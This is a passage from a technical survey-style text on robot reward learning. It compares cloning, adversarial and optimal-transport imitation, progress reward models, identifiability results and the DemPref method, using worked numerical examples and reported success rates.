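When the robot acts on its own, the half-centimetre error takes the gripper to a position the expert never visited. The policy has no example of what to do there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Flawless recordings don't help with this, because they don't show how to recover from an error.

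Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on a real xArm robot in *Watch and Match*. They recorded one joystick demonstration for each of 14 tasks, then started the robot from 20 different positions per task. Cloning succeeded in 36.1% of trials. In a harder test by Fu and colleagues, where the goal moved in every attempt, cloning from two demonstrations succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

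Larger policies and more recordings have not removed the problem. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a policy pretrained on a large collection of robot data, on 50 demonstrations per task. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 17% of trials across four tasks, including opening a bag and putting a package inside.

Cloning also needs recorded actions, while adversarial matching, optimal transport and progress prediction can work from video alone. All three turn the recordings into a reward and let the robot practise, so it can learn to recover from errors.

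### Adversarial matching

In *adversarial imitation*, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's. In the version for videos, its input is a pair of consecutive states. Let $D(s,s')$ be its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\log(1-D(s,s'))],$$

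and a common choice for the robot's reward is $-\log(1-D(s,s'))$. A movement that the discriminator puts at 50% then earns 0.69, and one that it puts at 90% earns 2.3. To earn more, the robot has to pass through the same states as the expert.

Unfortunately, this reward keeps changing. Once the robot reaches for the handle as the expert does, the discriminator learns some other difference between them, and a reach that received a reward of 2.3 may soon receive 0.69. The discriminator can also overfit when it has only a few hundred expert frames. Fu and colleagues give this explanation for the low success rate in their experiments, 5.2%.

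On the xArm, Haldar and colleagues started the adversarial method from the cloned policy and trained it for an hour. Its success rate fell from 36.1% to 14.6%. They attribute the drop to slow learning early on, so a longer run might have recovered. The two studies are good evidence against adversarial matching when recordings and practice are scarce, but they don't test it with plenty of either.

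### Optimal-transport matching

The optimal-transport reward replaces the discriminator with a calculation that needs no training. VOTP, the preference method described earlier, used optimal transport to match labelled clips to unlabelled ones. Here the same technique matches the frames of the robot's attempt to the frames of an expert video. Let $c(o_i, o_j^e)$ be the cost of matching robot frame $i$ to expert frame $j$, usually one minus the cosine similarity of their representations. With $T$ frames in each video, the computer finds the cheapest plan,

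$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{i,j} c(o_i,o_j^e)\,\mu_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \mu_{ij} = \sum_i \mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{T},$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the weight that goes from robot frame $i$ to expert frame $j$. The constraint gives every frame the same total weight. Each robot frame then earns

$$r_i = -\sum_j c(o_i,o_j^e)\,\mu^*_{ij}.$$

Suppose each frame is represented by a single number, the gripper's position along a line, and frames are compared by the distance between their positions. The expert's frames are at 0, 1 and 2, the robot's are at 0, 0.5 and 2, and each has a weight of one third. The plan with the smallest total weighted distance matches the frames in order, at distances of 0, 0.5 and 0, so the total is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The robot's middle frame gets a reward of −0.17 and the others get 0, which pushes the robot to go further in the middle of its next attempt.

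If the robot visits 2, 1 and 0 in that order, every frame still has an exact match, so the matching distance is zero. Plain matching ignores order, so a recording of a drawer opening would earn the maximum reward even if played backwards.

The representation matters just as much. Suppose the expert carried a bag of chips by its edges through positions 0, 1 and 2. If the representation contains the gripper's position but not how it holds the bag, a robot that follows the same route while crushing the bag also has a cost of zero. Fu and colleagues saw a similar failure on Hand Insert, a Meta-World task in which the arm should put a brown block in a hole. The robot copied the arm's movement to the hole but left the block behind. They attribute the error to the image network, which had trouble distinguishing the brown block from the similarly coloured table.

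Even so, the results were a large step forward in 2022. Haldar and colleagues' method first clones the demonstration and then practises with the optimal-transport reward. Simply switching from one objective to the other tends to erase what cloning taught, because the critic is untrained at first and its estimates are poor. They therefore keep both, and choose the policy that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi(s))] - \alpha\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^e-\pi(s^e)\rVert^2,$$

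where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight and $\lambda$ is the share of practice states in which the critic rates the cloned policy's action above the current policy's. If that is so in 80 states out of 100, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and training mostly protects the cloned behaviour. As the current policy improves, $\lambda$ falls and the reward takes over.

With one demonstration and an hour of practice per task, this method succeeded in 90.1% of trials on the 14 real tasks. With 20 trials per task, the gap between it and cloning is far too large to be luck. However, the goals stayed in the same place, so the robot only had to reach them from new starting positions.

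### Restoring order and timing

TemporalOT, a method by Fu and colleagues, takes the order of frames into account. A *mask* allows each robot frame to match only expert frames within a few steps of it in time. In the worked example, with a window of one step, the reversed route costs about 1.33 under every permitted plan, while the route through 0, 0.5 and 2 still costs 0.17. The method also averages the matching cost over several consecutive frames, which smooths out errors in single images.

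The table shows success rates, in per cent, with two demonstrations per task. The last column gives the rates for the reward of 1 for success, which uses no demonstrations.

| Meta-World task | Cloning | Adversarial | Plain transport | TemporalOT | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.2 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Button Press | 1.7 | 1.0 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 14.0 |
| Door Lock | 4.6 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 33.4 | 86.2 |
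| Door Open | 10.7 | 2.2 | 30.2 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Hand Insert | 2.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 | 0.8 |
| Lever Pull | 0.8 | 3.4 | 35.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Push | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Stick Push | 0.0 | 18.8 | 48.8 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Window Open | 1.6 | 4.0 | 22.4 | 55.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5.2 | 35.5 | 61.1 | 20.8 |

On Door Lock and Window Open, the robot found its first successes unaided, and the true reward then worked much better than a reward for resembling a video. On the other tasks, the robot rarely or never succeeded unaided. The table therefore supports the claim that demonstrations solve the exploration problem, but it doesn't show that they work better than a good reward. A reward given only for success is much harder to learn from than Meta-World's hand-written rewards, which score every step and which simulated teachers use to answer preference queries.

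Recorded actions mostly reduce how much the robot has to practise. On Door Open, Fu and colleagues also tried training the robot to copy the recorded actions before training it with TemporalOT. After 100,000 steps, the robot succeeded 55% of the time with this cloning stage and 17% without it. After a million steps, the rates were 82% and 78%.

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) restates a second weakness of transport rewards that Fu and colleagues had pointed out. Identical movements can receive different rewards, because the match for an early frame depends on the whole attempt, including later frames. The reward is therefore less stable than a hand-written one, though it doesn't require retraining a network.

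The mask creates a problem of its own, since it assumes that the robot and the expert move at the same speed. When Fu and colleagues sped up the Basketball video four times, success fell from 94% to 44%. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, tested this more severely. They took one video for each of ten Meta-World tasks, kept the first fifth at normal speed and sped up the rest five to ten times. Their own reward, ORCA, drops the requirement that every frame get equal time. It estimates the probability $q_j(t)$ that by time $t$ the robot has reached the first $j$ expert frames in order:

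$$q_j(t) = \max\big(q_j(t-1),\; p_j(t)\,q_{j-1}(t)\big), \qquad p_j(t) = e^{-\lambda d_j(t)}.$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is close to 1 when the robot is at expert frame $j$ at time $t$, $d_j(t)$ is the distance between the robot's current frame and frame $j$, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how quickly $p_j(t)$ falls with distance. The robot has covered the first $j$ frames if it had already covered them a step earlier, or if it has covered the first $j-1$ and is now at frame $j$. The reward at time $t$ is the probability of having covered all frames but the last, multiplied by the probability of being at the last one now. For the positions 0, 1 and 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the correct route earns 1 at its final step, while the reversed route earns 0.05 at its final step and never more than 0.14 at any step.

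Huey and colleagues measured how many steps the robot spent with the task completed, as a share of the expert's total. ORCA averaged 0.50, TemporalOT 0.11 and plain transport 0.04. ORCA's scores ranged from 1.25 on Stick Push, where the robot finished sooner than the expert, to almost zero on Push and Basketball.

Training with ORCA alone also failed to teach the robot the right order of steps in the Stick Push task, where the arm should pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. The robot pushed the bottle without the stick, because it started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the early frames. Huey and colleagues solved this by training with TemporalOT first.

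Hand-written controllers performed the demonstrations in these Meta-World tests, so the results are about as informative about human demonstrators as a simulated teacher's labels are about human judges. People hesitate, and their timing differs from one recording to the next, so tolerance of uneven speed probably matters more outside the simulator than in it.

### Predicting progress

Matching needs an expert video of the very task that the robot is practising. A *progress reward* can come from recordings of many tasks. In its basic form, a network $f$ receives frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames and learns to output $t/T$:

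$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f(o_t) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2.$$

Nobody has to label anything, because each frame's target is the fraction of the recording completed by that frame. Frame 30 of a 120-frame recording gets the target 0.25, and frame 90 gets 0.75. During practice, the robot's reward can be either the score itself or the change in it. If the reward is the change, a movement that raises the score from 0.25 to 0.40 earns 0.15, and slipping back to 0.25 earns −0.15.

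According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early progress reward models learned how close a state was to the goal, while recent work trains large vision-language models that take a task description and images as input. All models that learn from recording time rely on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion, which is reasonable for an expert who succeeds.

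Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the method at scale in *Large Reward Models*. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video in a collection drawn from 24 sources, including real robots, human hands and simulators. They then trained a vision-language model to predict each frame's position in its video, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, given the image and a task description. They used these predictions as the reward for improving a cloned policy on simulated tasks from ManiSkill3, a benchmark that was not in the training data. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% when using the simulator's own reward. The gain is weak evidence for the method, because they trained only one policy per reward and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by two or three points.

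Wu and colleagues' experiments on real robots are more convincing. They let a cloned policy attempt each of four tasks 60 times and scored the attempts with the progress model, with no person judging any of them. They then duplicated the best attempts, cut promising ones off shortly after their highest score, discarded the rest and cloned again. Success rose on all four tasks, from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% on pulling a tissue from a box. When they used scores from the same vision-language model without the progress training, success reached 95% on the tissue task but fell to 18% on the drawer task.

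### Failures that the recordings never show

A robot that drops a cup 80 frames into a 100-frame attempt has not done 80% of the task. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that a spill or a dropped object may not match any stage of a successful attempt, so its correct progress value is unclear. A model trained only on successes has no such frames in its training data, and may give one a high score because it looks like a frame from late in a successful attempt.

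One response is to make failed examples out of successful recordings. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure when the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure when it is to clean the pot. *RoboReward* also cuts videos short, so that the robot seems to stop halfway. Language models write the new instructions, and a vision-language model discards examples whose scores don't fit the video. The trained reward model grades the end of an attempt from 1 to 5.

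Training on these artificial failures cut the average grading error of a four-billion-parameter model from 1.45 points to 0.85. But most of that test consists of failures that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues generated in the same way, though people checked them. On the part with natural failures by real robots, the error barely changed, from 0.80 without the artificial failures to 0.81 with them. Both versions were also trained on natural failures that people had scored for progress, so the finished model depends on human scores as well as demonstrations.

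The model is still useful in practice. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues used a larger version of it to improve a policy on a real robot arm, and compared the results with training in which a person judged every attempt. On moving a toy monkey onto a towel, success rose from 5% to 50% with the model and to 75% with the person. On opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80% with the model and to 90% with the person. Each run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the model replaced at least 85 human judgements per task. Each condition had 20 test trials, so the two drawer results differ by only two successes.

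A model that scores whole attempts may be poor at judging progress within them. When Wu and colleagues used RoboReward as a progress reward throughout practice on ManiSkill3, the success rate ended at 53.4%, slightly below where it started.

Dream2Reward avoids the question of how much progress a failure is worth. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues train a network on successful recordings of robots and human hands to predict how the representation should change over the next half second. They then compare this predicted change, $v$, with the change that actually happened, $u$:

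$$s = \cos(u,v)\cdot m, \qquad m = \exp\left(-\left|\log\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right|\right).$$

The cosine measures whether the change went in the right direction, and $m$ is the shorter length divided by the longer one. The reward is $s - 0.3(1-m)$. If the robot moves half as far as predicted and the cosine is 0.8, then $m = 0.5$, $s = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and the reward is 0.25. A movement of the right size in the opposite direction gets a reward of −1, and a robot that stalls gets about −0.3, however close it is to the goal.

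In simulation, a robot trained from scratch with Dream2Reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time. With Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that estimates progress by comparing states, it learned neither task, although the predicted reward often rose. On real arms, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used each reward model to score the 50 demonstrations per task and 50 of the cloned policy's attempts, then steered the policy with those scores. The cloned policy alone succeeded in 17% of trials across the four tasks. Steering raised this to 34.5% with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, which also learns from comparisons, and 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine. With 200 trials for each, Dream2Reward's improvement over cloning is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over Robometer could be.

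Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also report that Dream2Reward scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one 95% of the time. But a score that only separated human steering from the policy's own movements would reach about 93% on the same test, because all 166 failures came from the policy and 200 of the 234 successes were recordings of people steering the arm.

Broader tests suggest that the problem of failures remains unsolved. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 2,800 test recordings of 35 tasks, including errors that the robot corrected, tried and failed to correct, or ignored. Models that tracked forward progress well often responded poorly when the robot undid its work. Some scores rose while a video played backwards, so learned progress rewards can make the same mistake that plain transport makes with the reversed route.

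*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and found a similar pattern. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them, which is how Wu and colleagues used theirs on real robots. Within an attempt, scores tracked how much of the attempt had passed more closely than whether the task's conditions held. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. Liang and colleagues also object to a common test of progress models, which checks that scores rise over a successful demonstration. Any score that rises with time passes this test.

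### Habits and missing details

Demonstrations can also share features that don't matter. Suppose every operator hovers over a drawer handle for two seconds of a ten-second recording. Cloning copies the pause. Plain transport gives equal weight to every frame, so the robot has to hover for a fifth of its attempt to get a perfect match. With targets of $t/T$, progress rises by 0.2 while nothing moves. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy trained with their reward inherits the flaws of its demonstrations.

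ORCA handles the pause, since the robot can cover a run of identical frames in a single step. It would still reward an unnecessary detour, because the detour's frames are among those the robot must cover. A more general remedy is to pool recordings from many people and places, as Wu and colleagues do, so that one operator's habits don't run through all the data. Pooling helps with habits that vary between operators but not with a fault that most of them share, and the arm that squeezed the middle of the bag of chips had learned from many operators.

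Hand Insert shows the opposite failure, in which something important drops out of the representation. More demonstrations of the same kind would not bring the block back if the network can't pick it out. Researchers can, however, use the demonstrations to tune the network itself. In *temporal cycle consistency*, the computer takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video that is most similar to that one. Training adjusts the network until the search returns to where it began. Two frames then have similar representations when they show the same stage of the task, even if the operators worked at different speeds. The reward is higher the closer the current image's representation is to that of a goal image:

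$$r_t = -\lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert,$$

where $\phi$ is the tuned network.

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned a network in this way on 500 demonstrations per task, far more than any of the transport methods used. They point out that this trains the network to recognise stages, which may not be what the person cares about. An owner may want the robot to keep objects out of one part of the counter, but the network can align the stages of the task without representing that area. Their method, RAPL, tunes the representation with preference labels instead.

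## What a comparison and a demonstration each reveal about the reward

To work out how much preference labels and demonstrations each reveal about what a person wants, researchers need a model of how the person's choices depend on the reward.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person tends to choose the option with the highest reward but sometimes slips. If $C$ is the set of options and $R(\xi)$ the total reward of trajectory $\xi$, the probability of choosing $\xi^*$ is

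$$P(\xi^* \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi^*)}}{\sum_{\xi \in C} e^{\beta R(\xi)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best option.

In a preference query, $C$ contains the two behaviours shown, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, $C$ contains every trajectory the person could have performed. If the person never makes a mistake, a preference label implies that the chosen behaviour has at least as much reward as the other. A demonstration implies one such inequality for every other trajectory in $C$.

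Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to get past a rug to reach a goal. If a person prefers the route around the rug to the route across it, the comparison rules out the half of the possible rewards that favour crossing. It doesn't show whether the person wants the robot to reach the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug does show this, because the person could have stopped short of the goal.

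### An example with two features

Suppose an arm carries a mug past a laptop. Let $x$ score the speed of a route and $y$ its distance from the laptop, and let the reward be $w_1 x + w_2 y$. From its starting position, the arm has three routes:

- A, with features (1, 0), is fast and passes right over the laptop.
- B, with features (0.8, 0.8), is fairly fast and keeps fairly clear.
- C, with features (0, 1), is slow and keeps well away.

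Only the direction of $w = (w_1, w_2)$ has to be learned, because the length of $w$ doesn't affect which route is best. Before any feedback, the direction could be anywhere within 360°.

Now a person who never makes mistakes demonstrates B. Since B is at least as good as A, $0.8w_1 + 0.8w_2 \ge w_1$, so $w_2 \ge w_1/4$. Since B is at least as good as C, $w_1 \ge w_2/4$. Together, these inequalities leave only directions between 14° and 76°, a range of about 62°.

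An ideal yes-or-no question halves the remaining range whatever the answer. Successive questions narrow it from 360° to 180°, then 90°, then 45°, so it takes three to do at least as well as this one demonstration.

With some luck, though, two answers can be enough. If a person prefers B to A and then B to C, the same two inequalities follow, and the range is again 62°. The second answer cuts the range from 180° to 62°, by more than half, because it was the less likely answer. If the person had preferred C, 118° would have remained. An unlikely answer can carry more than one bit, but the average over both possible answers is at most one bit.

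A demonstration of B carries about 2.5 bits because B is best for only 62° of the circle. A and C are each best for 149°, so a demonstration of either carries only about 1.3 bits. If every direction is equally likely at first, a demonstration carries 1.5 bits on average, as much as one and a half ideal answers. The maximum average is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, which is 1.6 bits for three routes and about 10 for a thousand. A real arm has far more than a thousand possible trajectories, so the maximum is much higher for demonstrations than for labels, although many of those trajectories are nearly identical.

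Suppose the person demonstrates B and then chooses between A and C. If they choose A, then $w_1 > w_2$ and the range shrinks to between 14° and 45°, a width of about 31°. Repeating the demonstration would leave the width at 62°, because the person would perform B again.

Demonstrations from a person who sometimes slips would eventually reveal the order. With $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $\beta = 5$, the formula predicts B in about 72% of demonstrations, A in 26% and C in 2%. A hundred recordings would make it clear that A is better than C, but asking one question would show this with much less work.

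Interpreting the demonstration also requires an assumption about what the person could have done. Suppose $w$ points at 45°, so that B is best, but the operator can't steer B's curve with a joystick and performs A instead. An algorithm that counts B among the options will infer that A is better than B, which leaves only directions between −135° and 14° and excludes the true one. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any feedback with an unseen set of options. In a preference query, the options are exactly those shown to the person.

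### With unlimited feedback

*Machine teaching* is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards remain possible when a teacher can give unlimited feedback of a single type. They prove that the answers to all possible comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of rewards than all optimal demonstrations do.

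Every inequality from an optimal demonstration is also the answer to some comparison, so the full set of comparisons rules out every reward function that the demonstrations rule out. It rules out more if it contains an ordering that the demonstrations don't imply, such as the order of A and C.

Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the teacher never makes a mistake, and that at least one of these extra orderings exists. The last assumption is very close to the conclusion, but it is mild. It would fail if the robot had only two routes, because the demonstration would already settle the only comparison.

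A result about unlimited feedback doesn't show how quickly the range shrinks as feedback accumulates. Suppose demonstrations leave a range of 62°, however many are given, and $n$ comparisons leave $31 + k/n$ degrees. Comparisons eventually leave a smaller range for every value of $k$, but this happens after 10 answers if $k$ is 310 and only after 10,000 if $k$ is 310,000. The proposition holds in both cases, but a person with one afternoon to give feedback should choose comparisons in the first case and demonstrations in the second.

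Larian and colleagues therefore also measured how quickly each type of feedback narrows the possible rewards, using a small simulated grid with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of one type, calculated the share of possible rewards that remained, and repeated this 100 times for each amount. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of rewards, while comparisons came close only with about 15 or more.

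This agrees with the two-feature example, but the test favours demonstrations because it counts each one as a single item, however many decisions it contains, and picks the comparisons at random. In a second simulated world, with lava to avoid, Larian and colleagues found that two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, which wasted many of the questions. When their algorithm chose both the worlds and the questions, the learned rewards led to almost no loss in worlds it hadn't used for teaching. That algorithm knows the true reward, which a robot asking questions does not, so its results show how much good selection could gain but don't predict how much a practical selection rule will gain.

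### How quickly the error falls

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit on the number of labels that their algorithm needs. Leaving out several factors, including the length of the task, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable gap in expected true reward between the learned policy and the best one. If 1,000 labels guaranteed a gap of 0.1, then 4,000 would guarantee 0.05 and 100,000 would guarantee 0.01. The square comes from averaging noisy answers, since the error in an average of $n$ answers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

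The factor $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to infer reward sizes from noisy choices. It is the largest value that $2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$ can take, where $z$ is the difference in total reward between two trajectories. $\kappa$ is about 5 if the difference never exceeds 1 and about 150 if it can reach 5, which raises the bound almost 900-fold. With a difference of 5, the person picks the better trajectory more than 99% of the time, so it is hard to tell from the answers whether the difference is 5 or 6. Zhan and colleagues reduce this problem by having the person compare single actions. The person judges each action by how much reward it gives up relative to the best one, an idea close to the regret model of preferences.

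The bound rests on strong assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of features that the algorithm already knows.
- Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the total reward of a trajectory has a known maximum.
- The robot explores first, choosing pairs of policies whose expected features differ in directions that earlier pairs covered poorly.
- The algorithm can learn accurately how the environment responds to actions, and can find the best policy for any reward it estimates.

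A neural network that scores camera images breaks the first of these assumptions, because it learns its features from the data. The bound also grows with at least the fourth power of the number of steps in the task, so it is far too loose to predict how many labels a robot needs to learn to open a drawer. It is more useful for showing that the number of labels doesn't depend on how many states or actions there are, because the robot can learn about those by practising without a person.

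*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how to infer a reward from expert behaviour. It proves that the squared error in the reward weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier work had guaranteed only a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, for a different measure of error. The paper also proves that if the environment has no randomness and the model of the expert is right, no method can beat the $1/n$ rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

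This rate is no faster than the rate for labels, because a squared error that falls as $1/n$ is an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each halving of the error therefore takes four times as much feedback. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their expert acts with a known amount of randomness, and they give more weight to errors that would change the expert's behaviour more.

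*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves that the minimum number of samples needed to recover the whole set of rewards that would explain an expert also scales as $1/\epsilon^2$. But $\epsilon$ here is the distance between the true set and the estimated one, not a gap in performance. Each sample is a query about a single state that the learner can choose freely, not a whole demonstration.

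These theorems suggest that the number of labels and the number of demonstrations needed grow at similar rates as the required precision increases, and that any large advantage of one over the other must come from the constant factors. The theorems don't compare those constants, so they don't establish how many labels one demonstration can replace.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Some differences between rewards stay hidden however much feedback a person gives. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When several rewards fit unlimited data equally well, the reward is only *partially identifiable*. The table applies their results to four changes to a reward, assuming comparisons of whole trajectories and noise that follows the choice formula with a known $\beta$.

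| Change to the reward | Perfect comparisons | Noisy comparisons | Optimal demonstrations | Noisy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action | Partly visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Changing rewards in places the robot can't reach | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

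*Potential shaping* gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is higher near a drawer handle, the robot gains reward by approaching the handle and loses it by backing away. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the start. When $\Phi$ is the same at every start, all totals shift equally, so no comparison changes and comparisons can't reveal the shaping. This ambiguity is harmless because potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

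Comparing short clips can reveal the shaping, since the clips end in different places. But if all clips have the same length, as they usually do in the Meta-World experiments, comparisons can't reveal a bonus of 1 added to the reward of every step, because it raises both sums equally. The bonus matters if the robot can end the task early, because it rewards the robot for taking longer.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either. But it can change what a robot learns in practice, because Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm in *PEBBLE*, also rewards the policy for randomness. Doubling the learned reward makes that bonus count for half as much relative to it.

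Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. If a person always picks the better of two trajectories, their choices reveal only which one is better. If they sometimes make mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes also shows how much better it is. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose gripping a bag of chips by the edges leaves it perfect 60% of the time and drops it otherwise, while gripping the middle always leaves it slightly squeezed. If a perfect bag is worth 1 and a dropped one 0, gripping the edges is worth 0.6 on average. The robot should therefore grip the middle if a squeezed bag is worth 0.8, but the edges if it is worth 0.5. Perfect comparisons of single bags can't distinguish these two cases, because both rank perfect above squeezed and squeezed above dropped.

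Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer the perfect bag to the squeezed one 55% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. Telling these cases apart takes around 200 independent answers to the same question, but a real person would probably repeat their first answer. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy answers depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A better question, which also works without noise, is whether the person prefers five squeezed bags or three perfect ones and two dropped ones.

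Demonstrations also can't distinguish between some rewards when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a light grip holds a cup 90% of the time and lets it slip otherwise. A reward of 1 for holding and 0 for slipping averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for holding and 9 for slipping. An expert's choices depend only on the average, so no number of demonstrations can separate these two rewards. The 2024 paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this result to every discount factor and noise level in the model. A single comparison of a held cup with a slipped one is enough to tell the two rewards apart.

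The difference does no harm until someone fits new gripper pads and the cup slips half the time. The averages are then 0.5 and 4.5, and a robot that learned the wrong reward would take extra steps to use the light grip. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's outcomes change, a reward learned from expert behaviour could have any average for that action. The problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on what happens next.

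Changing the environment can also reduce ambiguity about the reward. If there is no laptop on the training table, every route has the same value of $y$, and neither comparisons nor demonstrations on that table can reveal $w_2$. They also can't reveal it when the laptop is there but the representation lacks that feature. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that feedback from one environment leaves ambiguity that a second can remove, if trajectories in the second differ in ways that they couldn't in the first. For experts who act with some randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. An operator who has recorded 50 demonstrations at one table may therefore learn more from moving to another table than from recording 50 more.

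How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the robot has to do next. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this by the largest loss that any of the remaining rewards could cause. They criticize most existing methods for picking one of these rewards arbitrarily and treating it as the true one. In the two-feature example, the demonstration of B leaves 62° of possible directions, but B is the best route for all of them, so the largest possible loss is zero. If a box then blocks B, the robot has to take A or C. With $w$ scaled to length 1, either choice could lose up to 0.73 in reward, and a single label comparing A with C reduces the largest possible loss to zero.

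## What each kind of feedback costs a person

When a demonstration leaves open a question that one label can answer, it is natural to demonstrate first and ask afterwards. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called DemPref that does this. Participants gave both kinds of feedback to the same robot, so the study also helps show whether counts of labels and demonstrations reflect human effort.

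### Demonstrate first, then ask

DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. At first, all weights $w$ up to length 1 are equally likely. After demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, their probability becomes

$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\right),$$

where $\beta_D$ sets how far the algorithm trusts the demonstrator. In a longer study of the method, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, usually set $\beta_D$ to 0.02. If a demonstration would earn 50 under one set of weights and 0 under another, the first set then becomes $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second. The demonstration only tilts the odds, and preference queries do the fine work. Each answer multiplies the probability of every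 $w$ by the probability that $w$ gave to that answer.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before preference questions. The robot can use a demonstration to choose its questions, whereas the person would give the same demonstration at any point. In simulation, starting with demonstrations worked consistently better, though by a small margin.

Palan and colleagues measured how many queries a demonstration could replace on three simulated tasks. With one demonstration and 10 queries, DemPref got as close to the true weights as queries alone did with 30 on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with a Fetch robot's arm. One demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 queries. On the arm, however, three demonstrations worked worse than one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, because good ones are harder to produce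 for an arm, even for the optimiser that stood in for a person here.

### Fifteen people and a keyboard

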